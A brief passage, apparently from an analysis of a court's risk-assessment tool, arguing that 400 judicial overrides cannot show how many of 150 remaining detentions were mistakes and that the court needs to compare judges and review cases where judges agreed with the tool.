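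This result does not show how many of the remaining 150 detentions were mistakes, so the court still needs the comparison between judges. It should also examine some cases where judges agreed with the tool, because the 400 overrides do not include machine errors that judges approved.
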